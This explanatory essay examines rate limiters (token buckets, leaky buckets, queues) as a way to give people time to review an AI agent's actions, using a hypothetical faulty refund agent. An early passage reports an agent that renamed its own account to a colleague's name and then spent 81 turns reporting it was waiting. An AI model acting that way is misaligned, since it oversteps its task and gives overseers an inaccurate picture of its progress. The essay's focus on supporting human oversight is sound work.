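# Delaying or refusing excess AI model requests: token-bucket rate limits and human review time

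## Model requests, agent actions and the time a person needs to review them

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests or actions a system may make in a given time. Web services use rate limits to stop one customer from taking capacity that others need, and companies that sell access to AI models use them for much the same reason. The software that enforces the cap, called a rate limiter, can refuse an excess request, delay it until the limit allows it, or downgrade it, which means letting it through with lower priority or poorer service.

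For a web page, the choice between delaying and refusing excess requests is mostly about cost and convenience. It also affects safety when the requests come from an AI system that pays out money, deletes files or sends email, because someone may want to review those actions before they take effect. Both options slow the system down. A refused action has not happened, though the system may try again, while a delayed action is still pending, and what happens to it depends on whether someone reviews it in time and what the system does if nobody has.

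### Agents, requests and actions

A few years ago, people used AI models mainly as chatbots that answered questions with text. Models now write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic defines an agent as "an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use" in carrying out a task. The agent plans, acts, takes in the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs to check something with a person. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a shell for running commands, a database or a payment system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a harness, the conventional software that prepares the model's input, calls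 the tools and tracks the task's state.

A request is one call to the model provider's interface, or API, while an action is one thing the agent does in the world through a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It returns a structured message describing an operation, code belonging to the customer or to Anthropic runs that operation, and the result is added to the conversation. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, and a developer can program that software to delay the action, refer it to a person or refuse it.

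The number of requests can differ greatly from the number of actions. One reply may contain several tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, or none if it is only text. Some calls also fail and are repeated. In an example from Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, a command to read a file fails because the file does not exist yet, and the model repeats it after the step it depended on has finished.

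An agent may also take many turns and change almost nothing, so the number of turns can be a poor guide to where its mistakes are. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 turns, but the agent changed only two things outside itself, by renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, and both were mistakes.

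The word "token" has two unrelated meanings here. A text token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads or writes, and providers bill for model use by the text token. A bucket token is permission for one action in a token-bucket limiter, which adds bucket tokens at a steady rate *r*, stores at most *b* of them, and removes one for each action it allows. The number of text tokens an agent uses is also a poor guide to the consequences of its actions. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million text tokens, although Wang and colleagues note that the decisions in them are simple.

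### A refund agent with a fault

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an agent to answer customers' complaints and issue refunds through a payment tool. The agent normally issues up to 30 refunds an hour. One day a fault makes it issue 600 in ten minutes, at a steady rate of one per second.

The retailer has one reviewer, who can carefully check 40 refunds an hour. An ordinary hour's refunds take up to 45 minutes to check, so the reviewer normally keeps up. The burst of 600 refunds arrives in ten minutes but takes 600 ÷ 40 = 15 hours to review, or about two working days. Nobody can tell before checking which of the refunds are errors and which are owed to customers.

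A token-bucket limiter also applies, with *b* = 20 and *r* = 30 an hour. A full bucket holds 20 bucket tokens, a new one arrives every two minutes, and each refund uses one. These settings allow normal business, including a short rush, but the burst runs at 120 times the permitted rate.

### Where a limiter can sit

A rate limiter can only count what passes through it. A limiter at the model provider counts requests and text tokens, which may have little to do with the number of refunds. If each of the agent's replies contains ten refund calls, 600 refunds in ten minutes take 60 requests, or six a minute, which may look like light use. Anthropic distinguishes server tools such as web search, which run on its own infrastructure, from client tools, which run in the customer's application. A refund tool is a client tool, so the provider does not issue the refunds itself. The provider can stop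 sending replies, which leaves the agent without new instructions, but the application can still carry out refund calls it has already received.

The retailer can instead put the limiter in a gateway, which is software it controls and that its agents' traffic must pass through. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes such a layer, called an agent mesh. It sits between agents and tools, applies the operator's rules to the traffic and produces a record for auditors. The design also includes human checkpoints, where execution pauses until a person gives permission or supplies missing information. The constraint is meant to hold "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint", which is sensible when the agent itself has gone wrong. So far, the evidence for the design is limited to two illustrative use cases and a prototype that demonstrates selected mechanisms.

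Another advantage of a gateway is that it can count actions across all of a company's agents. Twenty refund agents that each keep to a limit of 30 refunds an hour can together issue 600 an hour, and only a combined count will show this.

The last place for a limiter is the tool itself, in this case the payment system. A limiter there counts every refund, including those from an agent that has bypassed the gateway. It can also use the amount and the receiving account, but it usually lacks the conversation that led to the refund, which a reviewer may need to judge it. *Tool Use Concepts*, a set of notes for developers working with Claude, recommends checks inside the tool function whenever a tool sends email, modifies a database or moves money, and suggests asking for confirmation before destructive operations. According to the same notes, the ready-made tool runner executes a function as soon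 as the model calls it, so a developer who wants a person to approve each call has to write the tool-calling loop by hand.

In the refund example the limiter counts refunds, so it has to sit at the gateway or at the payment tool.

### Review window and review effort

"Time to review" can mean either the review window or review effort. The review window is the time between an action becoming visible to a reviewer and taking effect. Review effort is the number of minutes a person spends checking the action. A thousand actions can share the same window, but the effort of checking them adds up.

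A limiter that delays refunds can allow more time for review, but someone still has to do the reviewing. If the retailer holds every refund in the burst for six hours, the reviewer can check about 240 in that time by working without breaks or other tasks, though a tired reviewer will check fewer or check them less well. The other 360 are released unchecked, six hours late. Doubling the hold to twelve hours raises the number checked to 480, but only if someone is reviewing the whole time. If a hold begins at 6 p.m. and the office opens at 9 the next morning, it may delay the refunds without allowing any more of them to be checked.

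The time available for review also depends on whether reviewers can see an action while it waits. If a refund waits six hours in a queue that no reviewer can open, the delay adds no time for review. Refusal instead reduces the number of refunds to review, unless the agent or the customer asks again.

A person using a chatbot has time to review its output, because nothing happens until they choose to act on the text. Agents act without that pause. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer than before. Operators who want time for human review now have to build pauses into the system.

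### Review before and after an action

A person who reviews an action before it takes effect can prevent it, while one who reviews it afterwards can at best undo it and stop the next one. A medical pilot in Utah uses both kinds of review. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults in the state initial acne prescriptions, which an AI system issues based on a questionnaire and a face scan. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages of supervision for such pilots. In the first, two independent physicians licensed in Utah must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the system issues prescriptions directly and physicians review them weekly afterwards. In the third, long-term stage, physicians audit a monthly sample of at least 10%, along with every case involving a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

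According to company figures in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the first stage covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, and the second covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports closer supervision after the first stage, with daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the regulator and the company both give the same, longer intervals between reviews.

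The review window and the physicians' effort shrink at different rates from stage to stage. The second stage of the pilot removes the review window entirely but only about half of the effort, because one physician still reads every case where two did before. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample, which may be as small as a tenth of the prescriptions, plus the cases with a reported problem. A patient in the second stage could use the wrong cream for up to a week before a physician sees the prescription. The state accepts this risk for a short list of topical treatments, which excludes oral drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy is generally more reluctant to test a use of AI when the possible damage from a mistake is larger or harder to reverse.

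The company must meet conditions besides the passage of time before the pilot loosens supervision. According to ABC News, these include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A severe adverse event sends the system back to full review by physicians. In a separate pilot for repeat prescriptions, run by the company Doctronic, the state tightened the test for leaving prior review. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of medications. A good record on one kind of action is weak evidence about another, as it would be for an agent that has issued many small refunds and then starts issuing large ones.

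Sampling afterwards is good at finding repeated faults but bad at finding single ones. If physicians review a random 10% of a month's prescriptions, there is a 90% chance that the sample won't include a given faulty prescription. If 30 prescriptions share the same fault, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The refund burst is a repeated fault, but checking a 10% sample of it takes an hour and a half, and by then the retailer has already paid out the money. Whether that matters depends on the reversibility window, the time within which the retailer can still undo a refund without the cost rising.

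Undoing an agent's work is often harder than stopping it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, with a median gap of 67% of the run's length before its visible symptom. Some part of the system flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the damage to the system's state. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 runs, and they cite work in which restored agents repeated completed actions, including payments. The figures are limited because Claude did the annotation, the sample contains only failures, and most of the tasks were research questions with no money at stake. Still, they suggest that a reviewer who waits for a visible symptom will often step in long after the fault occurred.

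### What would count as an answer

Whether refusing or delaying the excess serves the retailer better depends on two quantities. The first is the number of harmful actions that take effect before a person could have stopped them. A reviewer could have stopped a refund only if it was visible, there was time to reach it at 40 an hour, and there was a way to cancel it. The second is the legitimate work lost, meaning refunds that customers were owed but never received. Late refunds also count, but for less. Both numbers are needed, since refusing every request would prevent all the harm and having no limiter would lose no legitimate work.

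No published experiment appears to have tested how people review an AI agent's actions when excess model requests are delayed and when they are refused. The available evidence comes from queueing theory, providers' documentation, models of how reviewers work and older experiments on slowing down suspicious programs.

In the baseline case, with no limiter, a reviewer who happens to start with the first faulty refund is still on the seventh check when the 600th refund goes out. Deciding refund by refund is too slow, but the reviewer can also switch off the whole agent. If three wrong refunds in a row are enough to prompt that, the reviewer makes the decision after four and a half minutes, when the agent has already paid 270 refunds.

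## How token buckets and leaky buckets measure a stream of requests

Without a limiter, the faulty agent pays 270 refunds before the reviewer switches it off. To reduce that number, a limiter must first identify which refunds exceed the limit. A component called a meter does this by comparing the stream of refunds with the permitted rate and labeling each refund as conforming or excess. Telecommunications engineers developed the usual metering algorithms in the 1980s and early 1990s to check that each sender kept to an agreed rate.

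### The token bucket

Besides its rate *r* and its maximum *b*, known as the burst size, a token bucket stores only the current number of bucket tokens and the time of the last update. The software doesn't have to add bucket tokens one by one, because it can work out how many are due whenever a request arrives:

```
at the start:
    tokens = b
    last = now

for each request with cost c:
    tokens = min(b, tokens + r × (now − last))
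    last = now
    if tokens ≥ c:
        tokens = tokens − c
        label the request "conforming"
    else:
        label the request "excess"
```

The cap at *b* prevents an idle agent from saving up a large allowance. If the refund agent does nothing overnight, it starts the morning with 20 bucket tokens, the same number it would have after 40 idle minutes. An excess request takes nothing from the bucket, so making 500 of them doesn't delay the agent's next bucket token.

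The amount *c* that a request uses can vary by request. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, describes a common variation that sets *c* by the number of bytes, so a large packet of data uses more of the allowance than a small one. A retailer could set *c* for a refund by its dollar amount, but would then need a rule for refunds that need more than the bucket currently holds.

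*Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002), which describes traffic handling in internet routers, gives two rules for a request that needs more tokens than the bucket holds. Under strict conformance, which the pseudocode uses, the request is excess. Under loose conformance, the request passes if any tokens are left, and the bucket's balance goes negative. If $80 remains and a $100 refund arrives, the strict rule makes the refund excess. The loose rule lets it pass and leaves the balance at −$20, and nothing else passes until the balance is positive again.

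The strict rule also treats any refund larger than *b* as excess, even when the bucket is full. Bernet treats this as a configuration to avoid in a network, but a retailer might want it for very large refunds.

### The most that can pass in a given time

A token bucket limits how many requests can pass in any period, whatever the agent does. Suppose a period of length *t* begins with *B* bucket tokens in the bucket, *A* more arrive during it, and *N* refunds pass at a cost of one each. The bucket cannot end the period below zero, so:

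B + A − N ≥ 0, and therefore N ≤ B + A

The bucket never holds more than *b*, and at most *r* × *t* new bucket tokens can arrive, or fewer if the bucket is full for part of the period. This gives the bound:

N ≤ b + r × t

A stream reaches the bound if it starts with a full bucket and uses every new bucket token. Under loose conformance, slightly more can pass because the last request may borrow some of the bucket tokens it needs.

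With *b* = 20 and *r* = 30 an hour, at most 50 refunds can pass in any hour. The reviewer can check 40 an hour, so the reviewer would fall behind at first during a fault that lasts for hours. The reviewer would catch up after two hours, when the refunds passed (20 + 30*t*) and the refunds checked (40*t*) both equal 80. If the retailer had set *r* above 40, the backlog would have kept growing for as long as the fault lasted.

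The burst sizes of separate buckets add up, as their hourly rates do, so twenty agents with a bucket each could pay up to 400 refunds at once. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the general rule that *N* streams, each within a rate *r* and burst size *b*, together stay within a rate of *N* × *r* and a burst size of *N* × *b*. The textbook adds that the full combined burst occurs only if all the streams burst at the same moment. A fault in software that all twenty agents share could make them do so.

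### Two algorithms called the leaky bucket

The name "leaky bucket" refers to two different algorithms. Engineers usually credit the older description to Jonathan Turner, who published it in a 1986 article about the future of communications networks. In his version, each user has a counter that rises by one for each packet they send and falls at a steady rate. If a packet takes the counter above a threshold, the network discards it. The counter is like the water level in a leaking bucket, and each packet adds a fixed amount of water.

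This leaky bucket is a meter that mirrors the token bucket. If it holds at most *b* units of water, leaks at rate *r* and takes in water only from conforming requests, its water level and the number of bucket tokens always add up to *b*. Each unit of free space in the leaky bucket therefore corresponds to one bucket token, so the two label every request identically.

Turner's description doesn't make clear whether the counter also rises for packets that the network discards, but a literal reading implies that it does. If the refund agent's limiter worked this way, a burst of 600 refunds in ten minutes would leave the counter at about 595, since only five would have leaked out. At a leak rate of 30 an hour, the counter would take more than 19 hours to fall far enough for another refund to pass. In effect, the limiter would switch the agent off until the next day, which might be welcome after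 a fault but would also stop every refund that customers were owed in that time.

The other algorithm called a leaky bucket is a queue. Here the requests themselves are the water, which collects in the bucket and leaves through the hole at a fixed rate. In Bernet's example, such a queue on a connection limited to 1.2 megabits per second might send one 1,500-byte packet every 10 milliseconds.

A queue of this kind allows no bursts, even after a long quiet period. If five customers with valid complaints arrive together, a queue that releases one refund every two minutes pays the first immediately and the fifth eight minutes later. The token bucket would let all five through at once. With the burst of 600, the queue would take almost 20 hours to release the last refund.

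### The generic cell rate algorithm

Leaky buckets became part of the standards for Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), a technology for carrying telephone calls, video and data over one network in small, equal-sized packets called cells. Each ATM connection had an agreed traffic rate, and the network had to check that the connection stayed within it. In *Performance Characterizations of Traffic Monitoring, and Associated Control, Mechanisms* (1990), Berger, Eckberg and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories compared several meters for this purpose, including the leaky-bucket counter.

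The 1993 edition of ITU-T's *Traffic Control and Congestion Control in B-ISDN*, an international telecommunications standard, had an annex of algorithms for monitoring a connection's peak cell rate. In the later edition, ITU-T (2004) calls the method the generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) and describes it in two forms, as a leaky bucket and as a schedule of expected arrivals.

The schedule form stores one time instead of a counter and a time. It uses an interval *T*, the normal spacing between requests, and a tolerance *τ*, which is how early a request may arrive. The stored value is the next request's expected arrival time, *E*. When a request arrives at time *t*, the meter applies one of two rules:

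- If *t* is earlier than *E* − *τ*, the request is excess and *E* stays as it is.
- Otherwise, the request conforms, and the new *E* is the later of *t* and the old *E*, plus *T*.

The expected arrival time is also the moment when the matching token bucket would next be full. At time *t*, a bucket that is not full is therefore short by (*E* − *t*)/*T* bucket tokens. It holds at least one bucket token exactly when *E* − *t* is no more than (*b* − 1) × *T*, so the two meters accept the same requests if *T* = 1/*r* and *τ* = (*b* − 1) × *T*. The second formula rearranges to *b* = 1 + *τ*/*T*. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* prints (*τ* + 1)/*T* instead, which is correct only when *T* is 1.

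For the refund limiter, *T* is two minutes and *τ* is 38 minutes. The table uses a smaller bucket, which is easier to follow by hand. It holds four bucket tokens and gains one every three minutes, so *T* = 3 and *τ* = 9. The first six arrivals in the table come from an example in *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, with milliseconds changed to minutes.

| Arrival (minutes) | Bucket tokens on arrival | Expected time *E* | Earliest permitted time, *E* − *τ* | Label from both meters |
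|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −9 | conforming |
| 1 | 3⅓ | 3 | −6 | conforming |
| 2 | 2⅔ | 6 | −3 | conforming |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 | conforming |
| 4 | 1⅓ | 12 | 3 | conforming |
| 5 | ⅔ | 15 | 6 | excess |
| 6 | 1 | 15 | 6 | conforming |

At minute 5, the bucket is a third of a bucket token short and the request is one minute early. These shortfalls are equivalent because a third of a bucket token takes one minute to arrive. The excess request changes neither the bucket nor *E*, so a request at minute 6 conforms under both methods.

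### Metering and treatment are separate choices

Many explanations pair each bucket with a different way of handling excess traffic. The textbook chapter *Policing and Shaping*, for example, pairs token buckets with policing, which in networking usually means refusing the excess, and leaky buckets with shaping, which means delaying it. A reader could easily conclude that choosing a token bucket means choosing refusal.

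The pairing is common in practice, but the algorithms don't require it. In Bernet's model, a meter only sorts packets into streams. A separate component then discards, marks, counts or queues them, and the designer can attach almost any component to any output of the meter. *Buffered and Unbuffered Leaky Bucket Policing* (Gautam, 2002) studies leaky buckets with and without a buffer for waiting traffic. Only the leaky bucket as a queue has a built-in treatment, which is to hold requests until their turn comes.

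Bernet also shows that the calculation that produces a token bucket's labels can give a release time. If a request costs *c* bucket tokens and the bucket holds only *B*, the request has to wait (*c* − *B*)/*r* for the rest. In the refund burst, the 21st refund arrives 20 seconds after the first, when the bucket holds a sixth of a bucket token. A limiter that refuses excess requests rejects this refund, while one that delays them holds it for 100 seconds, until the missing five sixths have arrived.

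The choice of treatment depends partly on how often the meter is wrong. Berger and colleagues judged meters by how quickly they detect excess traffic, how often they mislabel legitimate traffic, and how much slack above the agreed rate they need. Improving one tends to worsen another. They analysed a leaky bucket using a model of a telephone call, in which stretches of speech averaging 59 cells alternate with silence. False alarms became rare only when the meter had a generous margin and let bursts of more than 50 cells through. Berger and colleagues considered some mislabelling inevitable, so they preferred to mark the excess and discard it only if the network became congested.

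A refund meter will produce the same kind of error. If a product recall causes 100 justified refunds within an hour, the retailer's bucket classifies at least 50 of them as excess.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A simpler meter counts requests in a window of time. A fixed window resets the count at set times, such as on the hour. A sliding window counts the requests made in the last 60 minutes.

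A fixed window can allow twice its limit in a short burst that spans two windows. Suppose the retailer allows 30 refunds per clock hour and the fault starts at 10:59:30. The agent issues 30 refunds before 11:00 and 30 more in the first half-minute after it. All 60 conform to the limit, although they arrive within one minute.

This doubling is the worst case, because any interval as long as the window fits inside two neighbouring fixed windows, and each of those contains at most the permitted number of requests. *Asymptotics for Open-Loop Window Flow Control* (Berger and Whitt, 1994) gives this argument and also shows that, for a broad class of random traffic, the busiest fixed window and the busiest sliding window contain nearly the same number of requests over long periods. Ordinary customers would therefore rarely come close to doubling the limit. A faulty agent issuing one refund a second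 can easily do so, as can an agent programmed to retry as soon as the hour changes.

A sliding window removes the double burst but needs more memory. Berger and colleagues point out that it must store the time of each arrival until that arrival leaves the window, whereas a fixed window needs little more than a counter. The extra memory hardly matters for a gateway that stores the times of 30 refunds, though it did for network equipment that handled many cells at high speed.

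A sliding window can still let the whole hour's allowance through in one burst. Berger and Whitt compared it with a leaky bucket at the same peak and average rates, with both set just loosely enough to pass a given stream of traffic, and found that the sliding window allowed larger bursts. A token bucket lets the retailer limit burst size separately from the hourly rate, which is useful when a person needs time to notice that something is wrong.

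### What the meter does to the refund burst

The first 20 refunds of the burst pass in the first 20 seconds and empty the bucket. After that, one refund passes every two minutes. At most 20 + 30 × ⅙ = 25 refunds can pass in ten minutes. If refunds arrive exactly one second apart, 24 pass, because the fifth new bucket token arrives just after the burst ends. Roughly 25 refunds pass and 575 are excess.

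If the limiter stops excess refunds from being paid, the agent pays 22 refunds instead of 270 before the reviewer switches it off after four and a half minutes. It pays most of the 22 in the first 20 seconds, before the reviewer can finish one check.

The retailer can slow down this first burst by adding a second bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes pairs in which a small bucket that refills quickly limits the peak rate and a larger one that refills more slowly limits the average. Suppose the second bucket holds one bucket token and gains one a minute, and every refund must conform to both buckets. Only five refunds pass before the reviewer acts. But on a normal day, if five customers complained at the same moment, the last would be unable to get a refund for four minutes.

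The table compares the meters on the same burst, assuming that no excess refund is paid unless its turn comes in the queue.

| Meter | Paid after 4½ minutes | Paid after ten minutes | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 600 | no limit |
| Fixed window, 30 per clock hour | 30, or 60 if the hour changes | 30, or 60 if the hour changes | 60 |
| Sliding window, 30 per hour | 30 | 30 | 30 |
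| Token bucket or matching GCRA, *b* = 20, *r* = 30 per hour | 22 | about 25 | 50 |
| The same bucket plus a limit of one a minute | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Leaky bucket as a queue, one every two minutes | 3 | 5 | 30 |

None of these meters can distinguish the faulty refunds from the ones that customers are owed. During the burst, the agent takes each new bucket token within about a second, so a valid refund in the same stream is unlikely to pass. After the fault stops, the bucket takes almost 40 minutes to refill.

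## Refusing, delaying or downgrading the excess

The meter labels about 575 of the 600 refunds as excess, and the retailer must refuse, delay or downgrade them. Network engineers have long had the same three choices, which they call policing, shaping and marking. The choice mostly affects speed and cost in a network, but here it also affects how many refunds a person can still stop.

### Policing, shaping and marking

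The usual definitions of policing, shaping and marking come from *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998), a design for giving some internet traffic better service than the rest. Policing discards packets that exceed an agreed limit, such as a token bucket with a given *r* and *b*. Shaping delays them until they conform. Marking changes a label in the packet's header so that later routers can give the packet poorer service. The design also lets a router forward the excess unchanged and only record it, which a retailer might do while testing a new limit.

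During the burst, policing and shaping release refunds at the same moments, but not the same refunds. Two minutes in, policing releases the 121st refund to arrive, because it arrives when a bucket token is ready, while shaping releases the 21st, which has waited longest. After the burst, a policer has nothing left to release, but a shaper with enough room keeps releasing a refund every two minutes until the next day.

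Policing can produce a fast start and then a sudden stop. *An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing* (Flach, Papageorge and colleagues, 2017) studied a week of traffic from Google's servers. Policed connections lost 20% to 28% of their packets, depending on the region, compared with 1% to 4% for other connections. Part of the cause was that saved tokens let a connection start fast, and when they ran out, the permitted speed often fell by more than half before the sender could adjust. The method recognises a policer by the losses it causes, so it probably misses mild cases and overstates the typical damage. The refund agent would face the same abrupt change, with 20 immediate payments followed by almost nothing but errors.

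Marking lets all traffic through and leaves a later component to decide what to do with the excess. *Analysis and design of rate-based congestion control of high speed networks, I* (Elwalid and Mitra, 1991) describes an ATM network that marks excess cells at its entrance and discards them further along only if a buffer there fills past a threshold. Berger and colleagues also preferred marking, because a meter sometimes mislabels legitimate traffic. Elwalid and Mitra add that the mild penalty lets the network use a stricter meter, which leaves users less slack to exploit.

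The retailer could downgrade excess refunds by sending them through a slower payment method. This is effectively a delay, and it helps a reviewer only if someone can cancel the payment before it settles. The retailer could also pay the excess refunds immediately and flag them for a later check, but in this burst the flag would hardly narrow the search because 575 of the 600 refunds would have it.

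The table shows what each treatment does to the burst if the agent resubmits nothing. The first column shows when the reviewer would switch the agent off, and the other two show what happens if nobody intervenes.

| Treatment of the excess | Paid after 4½ minutes | Paid after ten minutes | Paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 22 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Delay, with unlimited room | 22 | about 25 | 600 |
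| Pay at once and flag | 270 | 600 | 600 |

Refusing excess refunds and delaying them limit the early damage equally well. But refusal also blocks the excess refunds that customers are owed, while under delay the faulty ones are eventually paid unless someone cancels them.

### How long a delayed request waits

Suppose many requests arrive together at a full bucket, each costing one bucket token, and the limiter releases them in order of arrival. The first *b* use the stored bucket tokens and go out immediately. For the *k*-th request to leave, the limiter needs *k* bucket tokens in total. It has *b* at the start, so *k* − *b* more have to arrive, at a rate of *r*. The wait is therefore:

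wait of the k-th request = (k − b) / r, for k greater than b

With *b* = 20 and *r* = 30 an hour, the 21st refund waits two minutes, the 50th an hour and the 140th four hours. The 600th waits 580 ÷ 30 hours, or 19 hours and 20 minutes. The refunds in the actual burst arrive a second apart, so each waits slightly less than the formula gives, and the last waits about 19 hours and 10 minutes.

Doubling *r* halves every wait. Raising *b* from 20 to 40 shortens each of the longer waits by 40 minutes, but it also lets 20 more refunds go out immediately.

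A limiter that delays the excess therefore gives a review window only to refunds that have to queue. The first 20 refunds get none, and neither does a single wrong refund on a quiet afternoon, because the bucket is full. The wait depends on how many refunds are ahead in the queue, not on the amount or the risk. A retailer that wants time to look at every refund has to add a fixed hold that applies even when bucket tokens are available.

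### The bucket and the queue share one capacity

A real holding queue has a limited number of places, *q*, and the limiter refuses any request that arrives when they are all taken. Adding places to the queue reduces refusals exactly as much as enlarging the bucket by the same number of tokens. Berger (1991), in *Performance analysis of a rate-control throttle where tokens and jobs queue*, proved that the long-run proportion of requests refused depends only on the sum of the bucket size and the queue size, *b* + *q*. Berger was working on overload control at AT&T Bell Laboratories. An earlier memo, *Performance Analysis of Rate Control Throttle Where Tokens and Jobs Queue* (1989), reports that the company's 5ESS telephone exchange already used this kind of limiter.

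A quantity that Elwalid and Mitra call the virtual buffer content makes the reason easy to see. It adds the requests in the queue to the bucket tokens missing from the bucket:

W = requests in the queue + (b − bucket tokens in the bucket)

*W* is zero when the bucket is full and the queue is empty. Each accepted request raises *W* by one, either by using a bucket token or by joining the queue. *W* falls at rate *r* until it reaches zero, because each new token either stays in the bucket or releases a queued request. The limiter refuses a request only if accepting it would take *W* above *b* + *q*. Since these rules depend on *b* and *q* only through their sum, two limiters with the same rate and the same sum will accept and refuse exactly the same requests if both start with a full bucket and an empty queue.

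Here are three ways for the retailer to divide a total capacity of 120, with the position at the end of the ten-minute burst:

| Bucket size | Places in the queue | Paid | Held | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | about 125 | 0 | about 475 |
| 70 | 50 | about 75 | 50 | about 475 |
| 20 | 100 | about 25 | 100 | about 475 |

These limiters refuse the same number of requests, but they differ in how many refunds take effect before anyone can look. When the reviewer decides to switch off the agent after four and a half minutes, the limiter with the large bucket has let 122 refunds through, while the one with the small bucket has let 22 through and is holding the other 100.

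However, switching off the agent doesn't empty the queue. If nobody cancels the 100 held refunds, they go out over the next three hours and 20 minutes, and the total is again 122. The small bucket only gives the retailer time to cancel those refunds.

Tahir, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe the same difference in networks in *Efficient Policy-Rich Rate Enforcement with PhantomQueues*. They show that a token bucket that refuses the excess is equivalent to a phantom queue, which is a counter that imitates the length of a queue while packets go straight through. A phantom queue can reproduce many of the things a real queue does, but it can't change what happens to a packet after letting it in. For example, a full real queue can drop its least important packet to make room for a better one, but with a phantom queue that packet has already gone. Similarly, a reviewer can remove a refund from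 a real queue but can't recall one that a large bucket has let through.

Network operators often prefer policing anyway because it uses less memory and processor time. Tahir and colleagues estimate that a single shaper with 16 queues of 48 packets each needs at least a megabyte of memory, and an internet provider may run thousands of shapers. Shapers also use far more processor time per packet. These demands matter little to a retailer, which can store the details of 100 refunds in a small database table.

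A smaller bucket makes some customers wait. Elwalid and Mitra found that moving capacity from the bucket to the queue, with their combined capacity fixed, lengthens delays and smooths the outgoing traffic. In their calculations, the division made little difference once the bucket was larger than roughly the amount of data the source sent in an average burst. If the retailer's ordinary rushes involve a dozen refunds, customers would probably notice little difference between a bucket of 20 and one of 120. The faulty burst is much larger than either, so the smaller bucket still prevents about 100 immediate payments.

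A queue helps customers most when the limiter treats justified requests as excess. In the product recall, 100 justified refunds arrive over an hour, and a bucket of 20 with no queue refuses about half of them. With a 100-place queue, none are refused, and the last is paid about an hour and 40 minutes after the rush ends. A bucket of 120 lets all 100 through immediately, but it would also let through 100 faulty refunds.

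The 1989 memo suggests adjusting the two capacities during operation so that the limiter delays jobs in a minor overload and rejects them in a major one. A retailer could similarly keep the queue open during a recall and close it to new refunds once someone has confirmed a fault.

Berger's result assumes that refusing a request doesn't affect later arrivals, although a refused agent may try again. It also assumes that requests leave the queue only when a bucket token releases them. If a reviewer cancels ten held refunds during a burst, ten refunds that the limiter would have refused can take their places, and these are just as likely to be faulty. If the reviewer cancels refunds one at a time during the burst, the queue will fill up again within seconds.

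### A limiter that delays first and then refuses

The web server nginx lets the operator set this division directly in its request limiter. nginx's *Module ngx_http_limit_req_module* documents the `burst` setting, the number of requests above the permitted rate that the server accepts before it starts refusing them. By default, the server delays these requests so that they proceed at the permitted rate. It answers any further requests with an error, normally code 503 (service unavailable). `burst` defaults to zero, so a limiter without this setting refuses all the excess.

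The documentation's example allows one request per second with a `burst` of 5. If ten requests arrive at the same moment, the first proceeds immediately, the next five follow at one-second intervals, and the last four get an error. The `nodelay` option lets the first six through immediately. An intermediate setting, `delay=3`, lets four through immediately and delays two. All three configurations refuse the same number of requests, as Berger's result predicts.

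The name of nginx's `burst` setting can mislead, because it sets the combined room for immediate and delayed requests, not the burst size *b* of a token bucket. Other options determine whether the server delays any of those requests. An operator who copies a setting with `nodelay` from another website gets a larger bucket and no queue. That may be better for a shop's search page, since visitors get their results sooner, but for refunds it would remove the delay that a reviewer needs.

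nginx records whether each request passed, waited or met a refusal, and by default it logs delays as less serious than refusals. It also has a dry-run mode that counts the excess without limiting anything, much like the record-only option in Blake and colleagues' design. A retailer could use such a mode for a few weeks to see how often normal business would exceed a proposed limit.

The limiter has no command for listing, reading or cancelling delayed requests. It spaces requests out to protect a server, and a delay of a few seconds is enough for that. If a retailer put its refund tool behind this limiter, excess refunds would be delayed, but no reviewer could open them in the meantime. To review refunds during the delay, the retailer would need a queue that stores each one with its amount, account and reason and lets a person remove it.

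### When the next server is a person

Engineers add queues to rate limiters partly to protect the next server. A queue spaces out requests, so that server should get fewer sudden bursts and build up less of a backlog. Berger and Whitt (1994) tested this in *The pros and cons of a job buffer in a token-bank rate-control*, mainly through simulations, and found a smaller benefit than one would expect from the spacing.

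The queue could greatly reduce the variation in the gaps between successive admitted jobs. Its smoothing mattered less as the time scale grew, so it had much less effect on variation over longer stretches of traffic or on the chance of a very long backlog at the next server. This fits Berger's earlier theorem, because the total number of jobs admitted over a long enough period is the same however the designer divides the capacity.

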